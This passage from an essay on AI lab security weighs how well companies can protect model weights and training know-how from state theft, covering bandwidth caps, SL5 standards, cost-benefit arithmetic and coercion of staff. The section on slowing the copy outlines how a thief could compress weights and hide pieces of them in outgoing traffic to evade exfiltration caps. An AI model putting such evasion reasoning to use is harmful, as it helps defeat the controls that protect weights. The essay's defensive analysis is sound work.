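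The example simplifies by treating a country as a single attacker. Moonshot and a Chinese intelligence service have separate budgets and may want different things. A service that wants its hackers to have a model without safeguards might try to steal the weights even if distillation works well.

### Know-how

Both court cases concern know-how, and prosecutors did not accuse either man of taking model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that know-how is hard to guard because an algorithmic insight, unlike a file of weights, may be spread across source code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A glance at a colleague's screen can be enough to leak one. They count 44 methods of attack in nine categories and conclude that computer security alone is not enough to protect know-how.

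Know-how can also be worth more than a distilled copy. The answers to a million questions help a rival imitate one model, but a better training method makes all the rival's later models cheaper or stronger. The rival has to be skilled enough to use the method, just as East German industries had to be close to the West German level before stolen plans helped them much. Companies that publish near-frontier models presumably have the skill.

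Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, the opposite of keeping most of a company's code in one place. The first two of their five security levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The third adds formal classification of secrets. At the top two, which are meant to stop capable states, a company might have to work in isolated buildings and restrict remote work, travel and communication. Some of the measures could take years to prepare and need government support.

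Researchers who share ideas less will probably have fewer of them, or have them later. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". That is one former employee's opinion, and OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. But a company that fears an American competitor will overtake it next month may accept a higher risk that China steals its secrets.

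### Slowing the copy

Weights take up much larger files than know-how does, so a defender may be able to slow their theft. If a model fills two terabytes and a company lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the system that stores it, a full copy takes 200 days to steal. A thief who can shrink the copy tenfold needs 20 days.

Suppose that on each day of copying there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody notices:

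| Size of the copy | Days at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance of discovery before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 200 | 87% |
| 200 gigabytes (ten times smaller) | 20 | 18% |
| 20 gigabytes (a hundred times smaller) | 2 | 2% |

Engineers routinely shrink models to run on cheaper machines by storing each number with fewer digits. The smaller the copy, the more quality it loses. A thief can accept a greater loss than a business with paying customers could, and can wait a week for the file to unpack. A company that bases its cap on outgoing data on the full size of the model will therefore overestimate how long a theft would take, perhaps by a lot.

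The cap also has to leave room for the company's business. Ten gigabytes is roughly 2.5 billion tokens of plain text, which might be plenty for one isolated site but far too little for a data centre with millions of customers. Suppose the data centre has to send out a terabyte of answers a day, and a thief who controls its servers hides pieces of the weights in them. If the thief can use 1 per cent of the traffic unnoticed, they can take ten gigabytes a day, so a full copy again takes 200 days even though the cap is a hundred times higher.

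How long the theft takes therefore depends on how much data the thief can hide in the company's outgoing answers. If the company checks those answers closely enough to reduce the hidden share to 0.1%, stealing the full copy takes 2,000 days and stealing one compressed to a tenth of the size takes 200. Better compression can offset better checks, and a defender cannot know how good the thief's compression is.

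The cap works only if it covers every copy of the weights. Companies move weights between data centres and make backups, and these transfers need much faster connections than a cap would allow. A thief might also avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a two-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. A strict cap could make attackers more likely to use insiders with physical access, although the cases so far do not show this displacement. The cap would not stop an insider from stealing a training method, because a few lines of code can be sent over any connection the company leaves open.

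## Whether partial protection is worth its cost

An AI company that expects a determined state to get in eventually may still have good reason to spend money on security. The argument for doing so runs like this:

1. No defence that a company can build will reliably keep out a leading state.
2. Partial protection still makes a theft less likely, later or smaller.
3. A less likely, later or smaller theft is worth something to the defender.
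4. That benefit is greater than the cost of the protection.

People who reject the conclusion mostly reject the last step, though each of the others has its critics too.

### Whether states always get in

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies. The targets included sensitive networks that the CIA and the FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers had an AI tool called Artex that can automate attacks. If those agencies cannot keep a state out, a software company probably cannot either.

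Older evidence points the same way. Aftergood (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, notes that even the Manhattan Project, one of the most tightly guarded American government programmes, had to investigate more than 1,500 unauthorised disclosures. A disclosure can be as minor as a careless remark, so the number is a poor guide to how much reached Moscow. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on secrecy that included the physicist Edward Teller. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital.

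These figures are only guesses, and they cover independent discovery as well as spying. One of the task force's examples is also weaker than it sounds. The task force wrote that elaborate secrecy had not long delayed Britain or China in developing hydrogen bombs. Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives the dates as 1952 for the United States, 1957 for Britain and 1967 for China. China's fifteen years are hard to call a short delay, though they had many causes besides American secrecy.

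In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues against pessimism about security. He points out that no terrorist has ever set off a stolen nuclear weapon in an American city. He also notes that the companies that vouch for the identity of websites routinely keep their private keys safe, even though a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

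Very few people need to handle a warhead or one of those keys, whereas a popular model's weights are in use all day on many chips. But Brundage thinks companies could isolate the weights almost as well, because nearly everyone who uses a model, including most of the company's own researchers, can do so without access to the file. So even if no company can keep out a leading state today, some may be able to in five years.

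### Secrets that age and secrets that last

The claim that partial protection has some effect is easier to accept. The hackers in Washington had to go through a neighbour's network, and Soviet collectors met only about a third of their industry's requests in a year. Such obstacles often only delay the theft, and how much the delay helps depends on how fast the secret loses its value.

Ord expects that an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He considers this bad news because rivals would be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time to work on safety.

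But the two ends of his range, two months and two years, are very different. Brundage writes that no leading AI company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. An idea that leaks after two months reaches a rival while it still gives an advantage. After two years, most competitors will have found it themselves or moved on to a better one.

The Defense Science Board's task force wanted to match protection to the life of the secret. It proposed that every classified technical document carry a date for automatic release, normally one to five years away. It exempted unrepaired weaknesses in weapons and high-level war plans, since publishing the plans would not speed up anyone's research.

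Some secrets stay valuable for decades. In a case Brundage cites, Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Such forms describe people's families and finances and could still help spy recruiters twenty years later, so delaying the theft by a year would have protected those employees very little.

Encryption may protect messages only temporarily. Faisal reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Only messages that go out of date before then are safe.

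Model weights have some value that fades and some that lasts. Their commercial advantage fades within months, but if a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, a thief who gets it two years late still gets that help. Delay is still useful if governments spend the two years preparing, for example by stockpiling vaccines. It is also useful if freely available models can do as much by then, because the stolen model would add little to what the thief could already do, although the danger of biological weapons would remain.

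### What secrecy did to the defender's own research

Brundage thinks the main drawback of security is that it slows work, and that money is a lesser concern. The Manhattan Project is the obvious case for measuring that slowdown.

General Groves admitted to a Senate committee in 1946 that his security rules might sometimes have kept scientists from doing their best work, because scientists benefit from knowing what people in related fields are doing, but he thought military security mattered more. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for US Department of Energy officials who classify documents, includes his testimony. It also quotes a 1946 report on wartime science, which concluded that secrecy "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage".

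Neither Groves nor the report estimated the slowdown in months. Uranium separation, which took about 60 per cent of the project's budget, may be one example of it. The project developed several separation methods side by side, and nobody realised until very late in the war that using them in sequence would be far more efficient. Compartments may have delayed this discovery, but Ord, who tells the story, does not blame secrecy. The project could also afford to duplicate work, so it may have suffered less from compartments than a poorer one would.

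In one case, secrecy helped a great deal and placed almost no burden on researchers. German scientists gave up on graphite as a reactor material because they had made a faulty measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. American scientists measured it correctly and did not publish the result, and the Germans did not learn of their mistake during the war. Withholding the result did not require anyone to work at a closed site, but it worked only because Germany had no spy like Klaus Fuchs in the American project.

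Secrecy could also draw attention to what it was meant to hide. In August 1945, Groves released a public account of the project, partly to make clear which details scientists still had to keep secret. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem he had meant to leave out, and the second version dropped that sentence. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

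The evidence about Soviet science is limited. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* repeats the opinion that barriers between fields held back Soviet research, but gives no measurement, and Soviet industry had many other problems. The Soviet bomb programme was less secretive than the American one. A physicist who got lost on his first visit to its Moscow laboratory asked some children for directions, and one told him it was over the fence "where they're making the atomic bomb".

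The Defense Science Board's task force cited microwave electronics and computing as examples of the benefits of openness, because the American lead in both grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. It made a similar claim about civilian nuclear reactors after the mid-1950s. These are reasonable examples, but microwave electronics and computing were new and growing quickly, and nobody can know how they would have grown under secrecy. The task force's members were scientists and engineers, who had professional reasons to prefer openness.

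Secrecy can also lead to bad decisions because too few people check them. Shortly before the First World War, the British navy chose between gun-control systems in secret and picked the inferior one. The mistake hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland.

Losing staff may be the drawback of secrecy that has grown most since then. The American weapons laboratories had trouble attracting scientists who wanted to publish, and one member of the 1970 task force predicted that weapons research would be little better than mediocre within ten years. The Vietnam War probably put off many of the same people, so secrecy was not the only cause.

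Los Alamos at least had no competitor for its staff to join, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can quickly move to another company. Brundage reports that employees complain even about having to use a company phone. He also thinks requiring government security clearances would be unworkable, because so many of the people these companies depend on are not American citizens.

### What level 5 would require

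In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) detail what the top of RAND's scale could mean in practice. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading AI companies. Their document is a first draft and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

The company would put its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves within that network, each inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave, so nobody could try out a few lines of code there. Any transfer above a strict bandwidth limit would have to travel on an encrypted drive.

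The rooms would follow American government rules for intelligence facilities, with radio shielding, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Staff would fall into five tiers of vetting. Only people in the top tier could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

A company could not serve customers over the internet from such a network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be more valuable doing that research than answering the public's questions. The bandwidth limit might prevent even such a company from training one model across several sites. The restrictions would also affect safety researchers, since studying a model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights. To keep research moving, the draft allows people and AI agents to run less thoroughly checked experiments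 on the isolated network, outside the enclaves.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. They also want some security features that today's AI chips lack and that chip makers need years to add.

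The task force hopes to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the switching time as three to six months. Thiergart and colleagues also note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Level 5 could therefore be ready on schedule but after the model it was designed to protect.

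In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the American government lead a two-to-three-year national effort. He also cares more about having the option of level 5 than about using it immediately. Research slows when the tools are used, not while they are being prepared. He would start with small secure sites that run finished models but do not train them, then build full-sized data centres owned by the government. He estimates that the data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

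Companies are unlikely to pay that much, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose, for illustration, that a $30 billion facility cuts the chance of a theft from 60 per cent to 30 per cent. The facility is worth building if the theft would do more than $100 billion of harm. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm has a financial reason to pay for it alone only if the total exceeds $1 trillion. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down on its own loses ground to the others. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser quoted by Faisal, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks the government should require them to do more.

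Other measures are much less burdensome. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first in importance, and special hardware for protecting weights was also in the top ten. The most cost-effective projects were a shared library of security tools and guidance, specifications for testing defences with simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated-attack tests. Still, these projects would hardly slow research, so even a fairly small reduction in theft would justify them.

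### A break-even sum

Slower research and a lower risk of theft are easier to compare if both are measured in months. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A company is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival and will lose the entire lead if the rival steals its model. The chance of a theft is 60 per cent, so the company's expected lead is 4.8 months (40 per cent of 12). Security measures would delay its progress by two months.

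| | Chance of theft | Lead if no theft occurs | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new security | 60% | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| Effective security | 30% | 10 months | 7.0 months |
| Ineffective security | 55% | 10 months | 4.5 months |

The effective measures are clearly worth two months, and the ineffective ones are not. If L is the original lead, p₀ the chance of theft without the measures and p₁ the chance with them, then the longest slowdown worth accepting is

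L × (p₀ − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₁)

The effective measures are worth about 5.1 months and the ineffective ones about 1.3, while perfect security would be worth 7.2. Halving the chance of theft therefore achieves about 70 per cent of what perfect security would, which is a fairly strong argument for partial protection if going from there to perfect security is very expensive.

The result depends heavily on the size of the lead. With a lead of three months, the effective measures justify a slowdown of only 1.3 months, so a company that slowed down by two months would be worse off. An American company that worries mainly about its nearest American competitor is in roughly this position. If all the American companies slowed down equally, they would lose ground to China but not to one another. A common rule could therefore make it worthwhile to adopt security measures that no company would choose alone.

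The slowdown worth accepting also depends on how likely theft was to begin with. If the chance was only 20 per cent and security halves it, the company should accept a slowdown of no more than 1.3 months. A cut from 95 per cent to 90 doubles the chance of keeping the lead and would justify a slowdown of up to six months. But the absolute gain is small, since with a two-month slowdown the expected lead rises only from 0.6 months to 1.0. Somebody who believes that states nearly always get in should perhaps worry less about security than about what to do after the theft.

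The table leaves out delay, which is the main benefit of partial protection if theft is certain. Suppose the rival will always succeed, but security delays the theft from the third month of the lead to the ninth. The company then stays ahead for nine months instead of three, which is well worth a two-month slowdown. But if the company was saving its lead for a particular moment, such as a pause to test a dangerous new model, a theft just before then would still ruin the plan.

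Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. The history of secrecy suggests that there is some slowdown, but it doesn't show whether a given set of rules delays a company by two weeks or two years. A company could learn something about the delay by moving one research team into an isolated facility for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

### Guarding weights and little else

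Brundage would limit costs by concentrating on guarding the model weights very well. He thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive because they leak so easily. For the weights, he would require several people to approve any transfer out of the data centre, restrict the centre's cables to certain kinds of traffic, and repeatedly test the defences with well-funded mock attacks. He would also have companies and governments share the cost of developing the tools.

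The 1970 task force came to a similar conclusion about weapons. Its members wanted to leave research mostly open and protect detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques. They thought the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified technical information by as much as 90 per cent and then enforce the rules properly for the rest.

Brundage's goal is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. In the earlier example of a hardened target, each attempt cost the attacker $140 million, including the expected loss from exposure, and one attempt in five succeeded. A successful theft therefore cost $700 million on average, up from $40 million before the hardening. A government that could train an equally good model for $500 million would do better to train its own than to steal one.

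Raising the attacker's cost enough to deter theft becomes harder as models become more expensive. Brundage expects training runs to cost more than the roughly $1 billion that the Stuxnet attack reportedly cost, and RAND's top class of attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion for a single operation. A state that spends $1 billion to steal a $5 billion model saves a lot of money. American export controls on AI chips make theft more attractive by raising the price of recreating a model, but they also limit how widely a thief can run the model afterwards.

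Guarding only the weights would also leave a company's best ideas exposed. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, attributes the two years that spying may have saved the Soviet Union mainly to the idea that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. Soviet scientists learned this in March 1943. Without spies, they would have learned it from the American report of August 1945. The Stasi also gained most from a small share of what it collected. Thiergart and colleagues would protect the weights along with research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model.

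Brundage accepts that some algorithmic secrets deserve protection for a time, so the disagreement is about how many. A company could reasonably start with the few insights its competitors most want. Distillation is another way around his defences, though he expects a thief will sometimes need the original model.

### When one theft is a catastrophe

The theft of some capabilities may do worse harm than the loss of a lead. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that a stolen automated researcher would wipe out the American lead just when companies needed that lead so they could slow down and work on safety. In his view, America should not let its companies push the frontier until they are secure against states. He points out that in July 2026 a security start-up, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts.

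Partial protection is worth more when a single theft would be a disaster, because each percentage point off the chance of theft prevents more harm. Suppose that a theft, besides ending the lead, does as much harm as losing another 60 months would. The expected result is then −31.2 months with no new security, −28.5 with the ineffective measures and −11 with the effective ones. Even the ineffective measures, which were not worth having before, now improve the expected result.

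But all three results are negative, so on these numbers Harjas is right to recommend that the company not build the model. Building it makes sense only if security brings the chance of theft below about 14 per cent, assuming the same two-month slowdown.

A threshold like this is easier to defend than a demand for complete prevention. Even level 5 does not guarantee that theft will be prevented, so a company that required a guarantee could never build such a model. Holding back is also risky because, if a less careful rival would build the same model a year later, the company gives up its lead and the dangerous model exists anyway. This objection to holding back is much weaker if governments can get the rival to wait too.

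The Hacktron break-in supports inexpensive security measures as much as it supports holding back. If a start-up can take over employees' accounts, a state can do the same without its best tools. Closing that route would not stop a top-priority operation, but it would make many other attackers work harder.

### Pressure on employees

None of these sums includes harm to staff. If better network security pushes a spy service towards human agents, the service may bribe employees or threaten them or their families. RAND lists extortion as an attack method, and Nevo suggests that key employees may one day need special protection. Even a failed attempt at extortion can leave an engineer's parents in danger, which is worse than the time and money a company loses to a failed hack.

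It is hard to judge how often foreign intelligence services would coerce AI researchers. Prosecutors have not alleged coercion in either of the criminal cases at AI companies. Soviet recruiters rarely offered atomic scientists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better. Most AI researchers are unlikely to believe that helping a foreign intelligence service would be good for the world, so a service might be more willing to threaten them.

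Some security measures protect employees as well as secrets. If copying the weights requires two people, threatening one of them achieves little. The rule deters threats only if spies know about it, so companies should announce it. The protection is incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues would require a member of the most trusted tier to take part in every operation on the weights, and a spy service could probably find out who those few people were.

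Employees with relatives in authoritarian countries are likely to suffer most, because they are easier to threaten and may also lose their access under strict vetting. Nevo wants clear procedures for staff to report threats to the government, but these will help only if employees trust them. An engineer who expects to lose a job or a visa after reporting a threat has a strong reason to keep quiet.
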